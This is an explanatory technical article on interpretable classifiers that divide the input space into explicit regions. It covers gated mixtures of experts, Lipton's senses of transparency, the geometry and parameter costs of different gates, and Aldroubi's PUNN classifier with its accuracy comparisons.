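# Classifiers that divide the input space into explicit regions: what transparency they offer and what accuracy they cost

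## What it means to classify by explicit regions

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might classify a loan applicant as "will repay" or "will default", or a tumour as "benign" or "malignant". Each input consists of features, which are numbers such as income, age or the tumour's diameter. An input with n features is a point in an n-dimensional space called the input space. Most classifiers compute a probability for each class, with the probabilities summing to one, and choose the class with the highest. The decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest probability.

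Some classifiers divide the input space into explicit regions, whose boundaries a person can write down, and apply a simple rule inside each region. The decision-tree algorithms CART (1984) and ID3 (1986) made this approach popular, and many variants have followed. These classifiers are attractive because a person can read the decision directly from the model. However, a model simple enough to read may be less accurate than a neural network, which nobody can read in this way.

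### One straight boundary, and where it fails

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a constant:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The score z is a logit, a number on an unlimited scale. The logistic function turns it into a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. The decision boundary lies where z = 0 and is always flat: a line with two features, a plane with three, and a hyperplane in general. Raising feature i by one unit adds wᵢ to the logit whatever the other features are, so each weight can be interpreted directly. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the credit-scoring company FICO trained its models by logistic regression, the standard method of fitting such a classifier, and cited interpretability as a reason.

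Some patterns have classes that no flat boundary can separate. One is the exclusive-or pattern, in which four clusters of points sit at the corners of a square, at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A cluster's class is "same" if its two coordinates have the same sign and "different" if they do not. A line that separated the classes would give positive logits at both corners of one class and negative logits at both corners of the other. But the logits at the two "same" corners add up to 2b, because the weights cancel, and so do the logits at the two "different" corners. The value 2b would therefore have to be both positive and negative.

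A vertical cut down the middle of the square, at x₁ = 0, leaves two halves that each need only one straight boundary. In the right half, "same" lies above the horizontal axis and "different" below it; in the left half the order is reversed. The whole classifier can be stated in one sentence, and a computer can learn such a cut from data. Wang and Saligrama (2012), in *Local Supervised Learning through Space Partitioning*, started from a random division, then refitted the dividing line and the two linear classifiers in turn. They proved that this procedure reaches zero training error with high probability on the idealised four-cluster pattern. Wang, Trapeznikov and Saligrama (2013), in *Online Local Linear Classification*, used a noisier version, with a cloud of points in each quadrant and examples arriving one at a time. Their classifier settled after about 200 updates. Both tests use a pattern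 that suits the method perfectly, so they show that two regions can succeed where one boundary must fail, but give little evidence of how often real data look like this.

### Gates, regions and local models

The cut at x₁ = 0 is an example of a gate, the function that decides which region an input belongs to, or how strongly it belongs to each. A region is a part of the input space where one local model or one class label applies. A local model, often called an expert, is the simple predictor used in a region. With two regions, the classifier outputs f₁(x) when the gate's score g(x) is zero or less, and f₂(x) otherwise.

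A partition is hard if each input belongs to exactly one region, and soft if each input belongs to several, with weights that sum to one. *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1993) uses soft partitions to make the local models' estimates less noisy. Dividing the training data makes estimates noisier because each local model has fewer points to fit. A hard split also removes distant points, which do the most to determine the slope of a straight-line fit. With a soft boundary, data in one region still influences the local model in the neighboring region.

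One formula covers both kinds of partition. Jordan and Xu (1993), in *Convergence Results for the EM Approach to Mixtures of Experts Architectures*, give it in essentially this form:

p(y | x) = Σⱼ gⱼ(x) pⱼ(y | x)

Here x is the input and y is a class. The left-hand side is the probability that the whole classifier assigns to class y given x. The index j runs over the regions. The gate weight gⱼ(x) is the degree to which x belongs to region j. The gate weights are nonnegative and sum to one at every x. The term pⱼ(y | x) is the probability that local model j assigns to class y. In a hard partition, one gate weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so the sum reduces to a single local model. Jordan and Xu place decision trees at this end of a continuum, where regions do not overlap. At the other end, the weights do not depend on x, and every local model contributes everywhere.

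Their own gate lies in between. It computes a linear score sⱼ for each region and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, which extends the logistic function to more than two options:

gⱼ(x) = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Any two gate weights are again equal along a hyperplane. How sharply the weights change across it depends on the size of the gate's coefficients. Jordan and Jacobs explain that, with two regions, large coefficients produce a nearly hard split, while setting all the coefficients to zero gives each local model a weight of one half everywhere.

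On the exclusive-or square, suppose a soft gate gives the right-hand region a weight of σ(4x₁), and the local models give "same" a probability of σ(3x₂) on the right and σ(−3x₂) on the left. At the corner (1, 1), the right-hand region has a weight of 0.98, and the mixture gives "same" a probability of 0.94. At (0.1, 1), just right of the cut, the weight is 0.60 and the probability falls to 0.59. A hard gate with the same local models would give 0.95 there and 0.05 at (−0.1, 1), just left of the cut. The soft gate avoids that jump, but to explain a prediction near the border, a reader has to combine two local models instead of looking up one.

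Whether a classifier that fits the formula is transparent depends on how each term is chosen. A person may be unable to read it if the gate is a large neural network or if there are ten thousand regions.

### A small network, and what makes a larger one opaque

A neural network produces a bent boundary in a different way. Each of its units computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the result. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The units are arranged in layers, with each layer's outputs feeding the next, and a softmax turns the final scores into class probabilities.

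Two hidden units solve the exclusive-or pattern:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

The score for "same" is h₁ + h₂, and the score for "different" is fixed at 1. A reader can check by hand that the hidden units add up to 2 at both "same" corners, where the softmax gives "same" a probability of 0.73, and to 0 at both "different" corners, where it gives "same" a probability of 0.27.

Networks in practical use are larger. In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer network with ReLU units and a softmax output on United States census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It was right on 85.5% of the test cases. Even a small network of this kind, with thirty features, two hidden layers of 64 units and two outputs, would have 6,274 weights and constants.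 Anyone with the file can print them all, but a weight in the first layer has no fixed effect on the answer. It contributes nothing when its unit outputs zero, and otherwise its effect depends on every later weight between that unit and the output and on which later units are active. A ReLU network also divides the input space into flat-sided regions with a linear formula in each, but there are usually far too many to list. Molnar (2025) writes in the chapter *Methods Overview* that a single prediction by a big network can involve millions of multiplications, which no human can follow.

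A network is opaque in this sense if its computation is available but too large or entangled for a person to follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for functions too complicated for anyone to comprehend and for functions that a company keeps proprietary. These are separate problems, since publishing a proprietary formula doesn't make it any easier to follow.

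### Built-in and post-hoc explanation

There are two broad ways to address opacity. One is to build a model that is interpretable by design, so that the explanation is the computation that produced the prediction. For the two-region classifier, "x₁ is positive, so the right-hand rule applies, and x₂ is positive, so the answer is 'same'" describes the whole computation behind a decision. The other is to train whatever predicts best and then use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation of the prediction. A common technique fits a small linear model to the network's behaviour around one input and reports the linear model's weights.

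Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be that model, and the original would be redundant. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Worse, an explanation can predict the outputs well while relying on different features. Rudin gives the example of a risk model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Because those features correlate with race, a second model could imitate its outputs fairly well using race, but it would misrepresent how the first one works. *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations*, a viewpoint paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, adds that different post-hoc methods systematically disagree on the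 same predictions of the same model.

Rudin's argument applies fully to explanations that imitate the model, but less to narrower statements such as counterfactuals. A counterfactual is a changed input, usually the nearest one, that would have received a different decision, as in "with 2,000 more in income, the bank would have approved the loan". Such a statement can be exactly true of an opaque network without describing the rest of it, and Molnar counts counterfactuals among the methods that faithfully reflect the model's raw predictions. Molnar also warns that the line between the two responses is blurry, because even logistic regression needs some processing after training before its coefficients can be interpreted in terms of probabilities. Lipton credits post-hoc methods with the advantage of sacrificing no predictive performance, but cautions that people who optimise explanations to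 satisfy an audience may end up with plausible but misleading ones.

### Three senses of transparency

Testing whether a classifier is transparent requires a definition of "transparent." Lipton distinguishes three senses of the term, and a model can be transparent in one but not the others.

*Simulatability* concerns the whole model. A person should be able to take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but human limits are tight enough that the disagreement spans only a few orders of magnitude. A tree, like any other hard partition, may be huge even though the path to any one prediction is short. A person could therefore check a single decision of a classifier with a thousand regions without understanding what the classifier does in general.

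*Decomposability* requires each part of a model (each input, parameter and calculation) to have an intuitive meaning. A node in a tree, for example, might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model with obscure features doesn't meet this requirement. Even when the features are clear, a weight can be hard to interpret because its meaning depends on the other features in the model. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

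*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data, but deep learning offers no such guarantee. Explicit regions also weaken the guarantee. Wang and colleagues note that reversing the sign of a two-region gate and swapping its local models leaves every prediction unchanged, so the best solution is never unique. The exclusive-or square is also ambiguous because a cut along the other axis gives a different but equally correct description.

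Later writers have changed this third sense. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies it to the procedure a model uses to generate its output, as do Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three senses as nested levels, so that any simulatable model also has the other two properties. Lipton's version is more useful for judging designs because it separates properties that a model can have independently. For example, the two-unit network above is easy to simulate, but training is not guaranteed to find it.

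No family of models is inherently transparent by this standard. Lipton makes this point about linear models, rule lists and decision trees, noting that a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Whether a classifier with explicit regions is transparent depends on how many regions it has, what its boundaries mean and how its training procedure behaves.

### The disputed price

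Requiring a model to be readable rules out most of the models one might have fitted, and the best of a small set cannot fit the data better than the best of a larger set that contains it. For this reason, people commonly think that transparency reduces accuracy. A well-known chart from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises. Rudin objects that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units.

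Rudin argues, by contrast, that simple classifiers usually lose almost no accuracy on structured data, meaning tables whose columns are naturally meaningful features. With proper data preparation, complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well on such data. Rudin adds that a comparison on a fixed dataset leaves out part of the process, because people who can read a model notice errors in the data, correct them and fit the model again. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while reading the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly.

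The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Rudin's is limited to carefully prepared, structured data with meaningful features. Much then depends on where the features come from. Lipton describes a case in which linear models could approach the accuracy of neural networks only with heavily hand-engineered features. A comparison of accuracy would have shown almost no difference between the models, but the linear models were no longer decomposable, because their users could not say what the inputs meant.

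## The shapes that gates can draw and the parameters they need

A gate can divide the input space only along boundaries that its formula allows. A few regions are enough if those boundaries suit the data, but otherwise the classifier needs many regions to approximate one simple shape, which leaves more to store and read. Below, d is the number of features.

### Axis-aligned thresholds

The simplest gate tests one feature against a threshold, xⱼ ≤ t, and needs two parameters, the index j and the threshold t. *The Geometry of Machine Learning Models* (Gajer and Ravel, 2025) describes how repeated tests of this kind cut the input space into boxes with sides parallel to the axes. With d features, a box has at most 2d thresholds, two per feature, and usually far fewer because most features can go untested.

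This gate needs many parameters to approximate a diagonal boundary closely. Suppose that inputs fill a unit square evenly and that the correct division is x₂ > x₁, as when a lender asks whether an applicant's spending exceeds their income. Boxes can follow that line only as a staircase. A staircase with k equal columns, each cut at the height where the diagonal crosses the column's middle, puts 1/(4k) of the square on the wrong side. Reducing this to 1% takes 25 columns, or 50 boxes and 49 thresholds. If "spending minus income" were added as a feature, one threshold would be enough.

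### Hyperplanes and the regions they cut

An oblique split tests whether w·x + b ≥ 0, where w·x is the weighted sum of the features. It takes d + 1 parameters and produces two half-spaces, one on each side of a hyperplane. One such split can draw the diagonal above, but it cannot isolate a band. If very low and very high blood pressure need one local model and the middle range needs another, no single hyperplane can put both extremes on one side and the middle on the other.

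Several hyperplanes can cut the space into many regions. The maximum number for m hyperplanes in d dimensions is

R(m, d) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. To see why, add the hyperplanes one at a time. The first m − 1 cut the newest one into at most R(m − 1, d − 1) pieces, because inside it they act as hyperplanes of one dimension less. Each piece splits one old region in two. Hence R(m, d) = R(m − 1, d) + R(m − 1, d − 1), and the sum above follows this rule. Special positions give fewer regions. Three parallel lines make four, while three lines that cross at three different points make seven.

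Ten hyperplanes give up to 56 regions in two dimensions, 638 in five and 1,024 in ten. In ten dimensions, the hyperplanes need only 110 parameters. But if each of the 1,024 regions had its own linear model, those models would need another 11,264 parameters, too many for a person to read. Many regions might also contain no training data. Gajer and Ravel point out that only regions containing observations influence the fitted model, so a hard partition this fine can leave some future inputs in regions where nothing was fitted.

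### Linear gates with softmax

A linear gate with softmax avoids this growth by computing one score per region, so that K scores give at most K regions. Write the score as sⱼ(x) = θⱼ·x, where x now includes an extra entry fixed at 1, so that θⱼ holds d weights and a constant. The softmax denominator is the same for every region and cancels when one gate weight is divided by another:

gⱼ(x) / gₖ(x) = exp((θⱼ − θₖ)·x)

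The ratio is at least 1 exactly when the exponent is at least 0. The region in which local model j has the largest weight is therefore

Region j = {x : (θⱼ − θₖ)·x ≥ 0 for every k}

Each inequality describes a half-space, so the region is an intersection of K − 1 half-spaces, which is a convex polyhedron. Convex means that the region contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. If x and y both satisfy an inequality, so does any point tx + (1 − t)y between them, since

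(θⱼ − θₖ)·(tx + (1 − t)y) = t(θⱼ − θₖ)·x + (1 − t)(θⱼ − θₖ)·y

and neither term on the right is negative. *Modeling Expert Interactions in Sparse Mixture of Experts via Graph Structures* (2025) defines its regions by the same inequalities. Some gates leave out the constants, such as the one that Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) use in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*. The regions are then cones with the tip at the origin, so doubling every feature never changes an input's region.

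The boundaries of such a gate constrain one another. Because θ₁ − θ₃ is the sum of θ₁ − θ₂ and θ₂ − θ₃, the third boundary passes through any point where the first two cross. Three regions in a plane can meet at a point like slices of a pie, but their three boundaries cannot enclose a triangle. A region can also be empty if its score is never the highest, as with the third of the scores x, −x and −1 on a line.

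Convexity is also the main limitation. A ring around a disc cannot be one region, and neither can two quadrants of the exclusive-or square that share a class. The gate must split such shapes into convex pieces, each with its own local model, even when one rule would work for all of them.

The limit applies to regions defined by the single highest score, but many large language models use gates that keep the top two or more local models for each input. If a gate keeps two of three local models, each model is active everywhere except where its score is the lowest. That excluded region is convex, so the active region usually is not. *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* (2026) uses the same example.

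### From a soft partition to a hard one

Larger coefficients make a softmax gate harder. Dividing every score by a positive number T, called the temperature, before applying the softmax scales all the coefficients at once. If three regions have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 at some input, their gate weights at T = 10 are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, close to a plain average. At T = 1 they are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. At T = 0.1 the first region has 0.993 and the second has nearly all the rest. As T approaches zero, the highest score's weight approaches 1 and the partition becomes hard, except exactly on a boundary, where tied regions keep equal weights.

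Dividing all the scores by T does not move the boundaries, because the order of the scores stays the same. *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* makes the same observation about softmax in general. T does change the width of the zone where local models mix. With two regions, both have a weight above 1% only within a distance of 4.6T/‖w‖ of the boundary, where ‖w‖ is the length of the difference between their weight vectors, excluding the constant terms.

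*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the error that a soft gate introduces when the ideal gate is hard. In its example, inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the ideal gate switches local models at zero. A hard linear gate reproduces this exactly, while a softmax gate's average squared error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the largest coefficient it may use. At points more than a fixed distance from the cut, the error shrinks exponentially, so nearly all of it is close to the cut. The paper also covers the opposite case, where the best prediction is a blend of two local models and a hard gate has an error that no amount of training removes.

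Hard gates are also awkward to train, because a small change in a coefficient leaves almost every output exactly as it was and gives gradient methods nothing to follow. A common remedy is to start soft and sharpen gradually. Prasanth and Sharma (2025) do this in *Geometric Mixture Classifier (GMC)*, which gives each class several hyperplanes with scores z₁, …, z_M and combines them as

(1/α) log Σₘ exp(αzₘ)

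Here α corresponds to 1/T. The result is never below the highest score and exceeds it by at most (log M)/α. With α = 10 and four hyperplanes, the most they usually allow per class, the gap is at most 0.14. They start with a small α so that training does not settle on a single hyperplane too early, and they report that skipping this step lowered accuracy or made results vary more between runs.

### Counting the parameters

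Adding the same vector to every θⱼ changes none of the differences, so one of the K vectors can be set to zero without losing any partition. The gate then has (K − 1)(d + 1) free parameters. For two classes, a linear local model has d + 1. The total is

(K − 1)(d + 1) + K(d + 1) = (2K − 1)(d + 1)

With five regions and 20 features, the gate has 84 parameters and the local models have 105, for a total of 189. A network with two hidden layers of 32 units and two outputs has 672 parameters in its first layer, 1,056 in its second and 66 in its last, for a total of 1,794. With that many parameters, the gated model could have 43 regions.

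The comparison covers only size. Five regions may predict less well than the network, depending on whether the data suit five convex pieces. The 189 parameters are also not easy to take in at once, though under a hard partition each decision uses only the gate's 84 and one local model's 21.

The gate need not have parameters of its own. *PLUME* (2019) reuses the local models' hyperplanes:

gₖ(x) = exp(−γwₖ·x) / Σᵢ exp(−γwᵢ·x)

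The number γ sets how sharply the weights favor the hyperplane with the lowest score. When γ is large, an input counts as positive only if it is on the positive side of all K hyperplanes. With 20 features, five hyperplanes then take 105 parameters instead of 189. But the positive class has to be roughly one convex polyhedron, so this gate can't represent exclusive-or.

### Nearest prototypes

A prototype gate stores one point μₖ per region and assigns each input to the nearest one:

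Region k = {x : ‖x − μₖ‖ ≤ ‖x − μⱼ‖ for every j}

Here ‖x − μₖ‖ is the ordinary distance between x and μₖ. These regions are Voronoi cells, and Gajer and Ravel note that their boundaries are the perpendicular bisectors between pairs of prototypes. They look different from the regions of a linear gate but are a special case of them. Expanding the squared distance gives ‖x‖² − 2μₖ·x + ‖μₖ‖². The first term is the same for every prototype and drops out of the comparison, so the nearest prototype is the one with the highest value of

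μₖ·x − ‖μₖ‖²/2

The prototype gate's score is linear, with a constant that depends on its weights. The gate stores Kd numbers, or 100 for five regions and 20 features, compared with 84 for the linear gate, and it cannot draw any shapes that the linear gate can't. Its advantage is that a person can look at a prototype as an example, such as a typical patient.

Prototypes can also carry class labels directly, without local models. *Counting and Covering in Nearest-Neighbour Representations of Boolean Functions* (Anthony, 2026) describes how to represent an intersection of r half-spaces with r + 1 prototypes. One positive prototype goes anywhere inside the intersection, and its mirror image in each boundary is a negative prototype. An input is nearer to the positive prototype than to a mirror image exactly when it is on the positive prototype's side of the boundary between them. A triangle therefore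 takes four prototypes, and a single hyperplane takes two.

These counts assume that prototypes may lie anywhere in the input space. If all the features are yes-or-no answers, most points in that space do not correspond to a possible record. For example, two prototypes are enough for the rule "at least 5 of 20 symptoms are present" if one has the value 0 for every symptom and the other has 0.45, but a possible record contains only 0s and 1s. If every prototype must be a possible record, Anthony's exact formula implies that this rule needs at least 125 prototypes. Some rules of this kind need a number of prototypes that grows exponentially with the number of features. Restricting prototypes to possible records lets them serve as examples, but it can greatly increase the number of parameters.

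Even when prototypes can be placed anywhere, some patterns need a very large number of them. One example is whether two lists of bits share a 1 in an odd number of positions. A program can check this in one pass, but Hajnal, Liu and Turán (2020) proved in *Nearest neighbor representations of Boolean functions* that the number of prototypes a nearest-neighbor classifier needs for it grows exponentially with the length of the lists.

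### Balls and ellipsoids

Curved gates can enclose a region with a single formula. In *Partition of Unity Neural Networks for Interpretable Classification with Explicit Class Regions*, Aldroubi (2026) defines a ball-shaped gate as

q(x) = σ(s(r − ‖x − c‖))

with centre c, radius r and sharpness s. Its value is near 1 well inside the ball, 0.5 on the surface and near 0 far outside. It has d + 2 parameters, or four in the plane, and each has a plain geometric meaning. An ellipsoid replaces the expression inside σ with s(1 − (x − c)ᵀA(x − c)), where the matrix A sets the lengths and directions of the axes. This takes (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 parameters, or 231 for 20 features. Keeping the axes parallel to the features reduces that to 2d + 1, or 41. (Aldroubi also develops shell-shaped gates and puts gates in an order, which a later section covers.)

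Aldroubi compared a four-parameter radial gate with a 1,218-parameter network on points scattered around two concentric circles. The gate classified 98.9% of test points correctly and the network 98.6%. The similar accuracy is expected, since the gate had the right shape before training began. The result does show that a network can use over a thousand parameters to learn a shape that four can describe.

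Ball-shaped gates approximate boxes poorly, especially in high dimensions. The largest disc inside a square covers 79% of it, but the largest ball inside a ten-dimensional cube fills only 0.25% of the volume. Twenty axis-aligned thresholds would describe that cube exactly. Balls also fit long, thin regions poorly. A strip ten times as long as it is wide needs at least ten balls if none may extend past its sides, and they still leave the corners uncovered.

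### What a mismatched shape costs

Gates with flat boundaries can only approximate a disc, by drawing a polygon around it or inside it. The survey *From Circles to Convex Bodies* (Hoehner, 2025) gives the area of a regular polygon with N corners on a circle of radius 1 as (N/2) sin(2π/N), while the disc has an area of π. A polygon inside the disc therefore misses 10.0% of its area with 8 sides and 2.6% with 16. Doubling the number of sides cuts the error to about a quarter, and missing less than 1% takes 26 sides.

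A softmax gate can draw such a polygon by giving the inside a score of zero and adding one outer region per side. This takes 24 gate parameters for 8 sides and 48 for 16, while a soft disc gate needs four. With a linear local model in each of its nine regions, the 8-sided version has 51 parameters, compared with ten for a disc gate with one local model inside and one outside.

An inscribed polygon somewhat understates how closely flat gates can fit a circle, since a trained gate may extend past the circle in some places and fall short of it in others. The constants in Hoehner's survey imply that this freedom reduces the misplaced area in the plane by a factor approaching 8/3 as the number of sides grows, but it does not change the rate at which the error falls.

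In higher dimensions the rate gets much worse. The flat sides of a polyhedron are called facets, and each needs its own hyperplane. To stay within a distance ε of a smooth convex body everywhere, a polyhedron needs a number of facets of order

ε^(−(d−1)/2)

The exponent comes from the sphere's curvature. A sphere of radius 1 curves away from a flat plane by about ρ²/2 at a distance ρ from the point where they touch, so a facet that is accurate to ε can cover a patch only about √ε wide. The surface has d − 1 dimensions, so covering it takes about (1/√ε)^(d−1) patches. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, this is 10 facets in two dimensions, 100 in three and a billion in ten, where a ball gate has 12 parameters.

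Dudley proved in the 1970s that no convex body, smooth or not, needs more than this order. *Optimal Area-Sensitive Bounds for Polytope Approximation* (2023) notes that the bound is tight for the ball. *Dual volume approximation of the Euclidean ball by polytopes* (2026) finds upper and lower bounds that match this rate under another measure of error.

Real classifiers may need fewer facets than the ball. The ball is a hard case because it curves equally everywhere, so it has no flatter part where fewer facets would be enough. A classifier also has to be accurate only where inputs occur, which may be a small part of the surface. The bound applies only to flat-sided regions. With a soft gate, the line where the mixed class probability equals one half can curve, even though every gate boundary is straight.

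He and colleagues show that the mismatch remains when one local model covers an inner disc and another covers the ring around it. The error of a linear softmax gate then stays above a fixed level however large its coefficients grow, while the error of a gate with quadratic scores, which can form circular boundaries, tends to zero. They also simulated data with straight, quadratic and irregular boundaries and fitted both gates and a third kind, which spreads bell-shaped curves over a grid and learns separate weights at each grid point. The table gives the average total difference between fitted and true gate weights, on a scale from 0 to 2.

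| Fitted gate | Straight boundaries (400 examples) | Quadratic boundaries (400 examples) | Irregular boundaries (1,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.081 | 0.220 | 0.713 |
| Quadratic | 0.151 | 0.133 | 0.821 |
| Grid | 0.188 | 0.181 | 0.713 |

On the first two kinds of data, the gate with the matching shape did best. Extra flexibility made results worse when the true boundaries were straight. On irregular boundaries, the grid gate only tied with the linear one, although its squared error was lower (0.266 against 0.322), and none of the three gates came close to the true weights. The grid gate is practical only with few features, because at a spacing of 0.1 it has 121 grid points in two dimensions and about 26 billion in ten.

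### Why universal approximation does not settle the size

Universal approximation theorems, which people sometimes cite to defend a restricted family of gates, put no limit on the number of regions or units a model may need. Models with linear softmax gates can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set as closely as desired, even if every local model is a constant. Aldroubi proves a similar result for class probabilities built from neural-network gates. Both results guarantee only that some finite number of regions or units is enough for each target and tolerance. Aldroubi points out that the result for neural-network gates does not cover a network of fixed size.

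A statement about size needs a rate. He and colleagues give one for functions on the unit cube that change by at most L per unit of distance. With K regions, a hard linear gate and constant local models, the worst-case error is at most

L√d / (2⌊K^(1/d)⌋)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This is the error from slicing the cube into equal small cubes and using one constant in each. For L = 1 and an error of 0.1, the formula asks for 64 regions in two dimensions and about 1.1 trillion in ten. It is only an upper limit, and a function with a convenient shape may need very few regions. But a person who knows nothing about the shape has no better guarantee from this result.

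Neural networks with one hidden layer are also universal approximators, but the size they need can be very large. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (2016) proves that such a network needs a number of units exponential in the dimension if it must accurately tell the inside of a ball from the outside whatever the distribution of inputs; a second hidden layer makes the task easy.

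## Models whose regions are the classes themselves

In most designs with gates, a gate picks a region and a separate local model picks the class. Two recent classifiers instead attach a class to each region, without a local model. The Partition of Unity Neural Network (PUNN), by Aldroubi, puts the classes in a fixed order and gives each one except the last a gate, which may be curved. The Geometric Mixture Classifier (GMC), by Prasanth and Sharma, gives each class several hyperplanes and predicts the class with the highest pooled score.

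### A chain of gates

A PUNN for k classes has k − 1 gates. Each gate has a value qᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, and the class probabilities are

h₁ = q₁

hᵢ = qᵢ(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qᵢ₋₁) for i = 2, …, k − 1

hₖ = (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₖ₋₁)

The first class gets a share q₁ of the total probability, the second gets a share q₂ of what is left, and so on, with the last class getting the remainder. Let Rᵢ be the probability left after i gates, with R₀ = 1. Then Rᵢ = Rᵢ₋₁(1 − qᵢ), so each class i before the last has probability hᵢ = Rᵢ₋₁qᵢ = Rᵢ₋₁ − Rᵢ. The first k − 1 probabilities sum to 1 − Rₖ₋₁ because the intermediate terms cancel, and the last class adds Rₖ₋₁. The probabilities therefore sum to one without a softmax.

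Statisticians used this recursion before PUNN and call it stick-breaking, because it resembles breaking pieces off a stick of length one. Zhang and Zhou (2016), in *Permuted and Augmented Stick-Breaking Bayesian Multinomial Regression*, used it to turn yes-or-no classifiers into classifiers for many classes. PUNN mainly adds the choice of gates, which can be neural networks or simple geometric shapes.

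With two classes there is only one gate, so h₁ = q₁ and h₂ = 1 − q₁. If a neural network with a logistic output computes that gate, the whole model is an ordinary neural network, as Aldroubi acknowledges. Results on two-class problems with such gates therefore provide no evidence about the chain.

### What a trace of the gates tells a reader

PUNN's main claim to transparency is that a person can list the gate values for an input and see how they produce the answer. Aldroubi publishes such a trace for a handwritten digit. The gates for 2, 3 and 7 have values of 0.31, 0.37 and 1.00, and the other gates up to 7 are close to zero. The probabilities follow by hand:

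- digit 2: 0.31
- digit 3: 0.69 × 0.37 = 0.26
- digit 7: 0.69 × 0.63 × 1.00 = 0.43

The model predicts 7, and its gate for 7 is fully open, at 1.00. A gate's value is the probability of its class given that none of the earlier classes applies, so this value rules out 8 and 9 but not the earlier classes. Two of those, 2 and 3, together have more than half of the total probability, which leaves less than half for 7.

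The gates in such a trace depend on the order of the classes. If the order were 7, 3, 2, the same three probabilities would require gates of 0.43 for 7, 0.46 for 3 and 1.00 (fully open) for 2. A reader who took each gate as a measure of how well the image fits that digit would draw opposite conclusions from two models that give the same probabilities.

It is also possible to compute a trace of this kind for any classifier that outputs positive probabilities p₁, …, pₖ, by setting

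qᵢ = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pᵢ₊₁ + … + pₖ)

Aldroubi derives the earlier approximation result from this formula. But the formula also means that an ordinary softmax network with outputs of 0.31, 0.26 and 0.43 has the same trace, up to rounding. PUNN computes its gates directly, so its trace records the actual computation, whereas the softmax network's trace has to be reconstructed from its outputs. Given the order of the classes, though, the gate values add no information to the probabilities.

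The predicted class is also not always the first one whose gate is above one half. Suppose that three classes have gates q₁ = 0.45 and q₂ = 0.6. Their probabilities are 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22, so the first class wins although only the second gate is above one half. The region where one PUNN class is the most probable is defined by inequalities between products of gates. Softmax class regions also have to be extracted from inequalities, between logits, though Aldroubi contrasts PUNN with softmax classifiers on this point.

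How much the trace explains depends mostly on how the gates are computed. If a gate is a ball, a reader can see that the input lies, say, 1.4 units from the centre of a ball with a radius of 1, and which features put it there. When networks compute the gates, the reader can trace the decision back only as far as the gate values. In one design that Aldroubi tested on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each of the nine gates is a network with 267,009 parameters. Another published trace concerns a 5 that the model classified as a 6. The gate for 5 has a value of only 0.023, so nearly all of the probability passes on to the 6. This locates the mistake but doesn't explain why the value was so low, because an opaque network computed it.

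### Shaped gates on small data

The readable versions of PUNN use the ball and ellipsoid gates described earlier, or a more flexible gate that Aldroubi calls a direction-dependent shell. It has a centre c, an inner radius r₁ and an outer radius r₂, and both radii may vary with the direction n from the centre to the input. The gate first computes

t(x) = (‖x − c‖ − r₁(n)) / (r₂(n) − r₁(n))

The value of t is 0 on the inner surface and 1 on the outer one. A smooth function of t makes the gate open between the two surfaces and closed elsewhere. Constant radii give a ring in the plane or a hollow sphere in three dimensions, and an inner radius of zero gives a solid shape. In the plane, the outer radius can be a Fourier series in the angle, with a constant and K sine-cosine pairs, which takes 2K + 1 coefficients. The resulting region need not be convex, but any ray from the centre crosses each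 surface only once, so a single shell cannot follow a spiral.

Aldroubi compared shaped gates with a network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. The Circles and Concentric Rings datasets consist of artificial points around a common centre, and Moons consists of two interlocking half-circles. Iris contains four measurements of each of 150 flowers from three species.

| Data | Gates | Accuracy with shaped gates | Parameters | Accuracy of the network | Parameters |
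|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | Ball | 98.9% | 4 | 98.6% | 1,218 |
| Moons | Shell with Fourier radius | 98.6% | 24 | 100.0% | 1,218 |
| Concentric Rings | Constant shells | 100.0% | 8 | 100.0% | 1,251 |
| Iris | Axis-aligned ellipsoids | 95.3% | 20 | 93.3% | 1,315 |

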